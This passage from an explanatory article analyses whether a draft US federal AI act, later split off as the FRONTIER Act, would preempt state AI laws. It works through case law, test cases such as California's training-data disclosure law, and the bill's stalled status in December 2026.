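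Bullock doubts that courts would keep the override that narrow. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". It is narrower than "relating to" but arguably broader than "expressly regulates", which the federal anti-spam law uses to preempt only state laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects judges to consider what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the sales ban in effect did so. By the same logic, a rule for chatbot operators could be preempted if the only realistic way to obey it was to retrain the model. Bullock thinks the Act would almost certainly preempt the Texas law and Colorado's new SB 26-189, and might preempt child safety laws such as Idaho's.

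The Substack essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies directly to Bullock, pointing out that he often writes "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The draft defines a model as a set of learned parameter values, or weights. A chatbot or a hiring tool is a system built around a model, and many companies that build such systems never train one. The draft also expressly preserves state laws on the "implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI systems. A chatbot company in Idaho can comply with state law through output filters, account settings and crisis protocols, without changing the weights.

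The reply is right about Idaho, and it makes Bullock's "almost certainly" hard to defend for the whole Colorado law. But it understates how many developers the draft covers. It describes frontier models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and come from a few companies, while the draft covers "any artificial intelligence model" and counts fine-tuning as development. A small firm that trains its own program to rank job applications has also produced a set of weights. The Act would override state rules on how that firm trains its program, but the federal safety duties that Bullock describes apply to frontier companies. For smaller developers, the Act would therefore work much like a three-year moratorium, removing state rules on training and replacing them with very little.

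### Three test cases

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the data they trained on. Bullock expects the Act to override it, and the reply agrees that the law's rules on documenting training data probably count as regulating model development. California could argue that the law regulates deployment because the duty arises only when a company releases a product. That argument is weak, because the company must disclose how it developed the model. The Act's model cards would cover a model's capabilities, limits and safety results, which are not a substitute for information about training data.

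A state might require employers to test a hiring tool for bias every year and tell applicants that they use one. The Act would probably not override this rule, since it governs the use of a system after deployment. The rule should also pass Bullock's practical test, because an employer can comply by switching vendors or having a person review the results. If the state instead required the vendor to train its model on a representative sample of applicants, the Act would probably override that rule because it governs training.

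A family sues a developer for negligence, claiming that its chatbot gave a relative fatal medical advice and that the developer had skipped obvious tests before release. Such testing is part of development as the draft Act defines it. But negligence law applies to every business, so it is generally applicable and does not "specifically" regulate AI models. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether preemption clauses block negligence suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices did block them, but in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on state boat safety laws and regulations did not. The Act's clause is closer to the one in *Sprietsma*, so the family's suit should go ahead.

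The developer could still argue implied preemption, as in *Geier*, on the ground that Congress chose a system of audits and a jury should not demand more. A sentence in the Act preserving tort claims would remove most of that risk. Without one, a court could make the trade that Weil and Arnold opposed, even though Congress never voted for it.

### Bullock's verdict on the Act

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

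Arnold values the federal half because states cannot easily do what it does. SB 53 lets a company comply with a vague document, such as xAI's bare-bones safety framework, whereas the Commerce Department could set minimum standards. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. A federal regulator could license auditors and revoke their licences. He also finds gaps in the draft, which would protect whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal law and leaves unclear what happens when an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate.

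His main objection is that the Act would block laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects AI's risks to grow and state legislatures to respond faster than Congress, so the Act could lock in rules written for the models of 2026. The reply does not address this objection, which holds even if "model development" is as narrow as the reply's author believes. Bullock would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting that override only state rules on the same subjects. He also warned critics against simply rejecting the draft. If Congress does nothing, he expects more improvised decisions like the government's use of export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw a model.

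### Where the Act stands in December 2026

The Great American AI Act has not become law. On 23 July 2026 its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill would preempt only new state obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and would preserve state authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. That is close to the exchange Bullock asked for. California's training-data law would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

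The FRONTIER Act would, however, limit the states on incident reporting, where Arnold has most clearly called for stronger rules. Parts of the bill resemble Arnold's August list. Developers' safety frameworks would have to cover decisions about internal use, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But if the federal definition of an incident were as narrow as the states', no state could correct that.

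LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Eleven other AI bills or related measures may have moved faster, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). There is no sign of a floor vote on the FRONTIER Act by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
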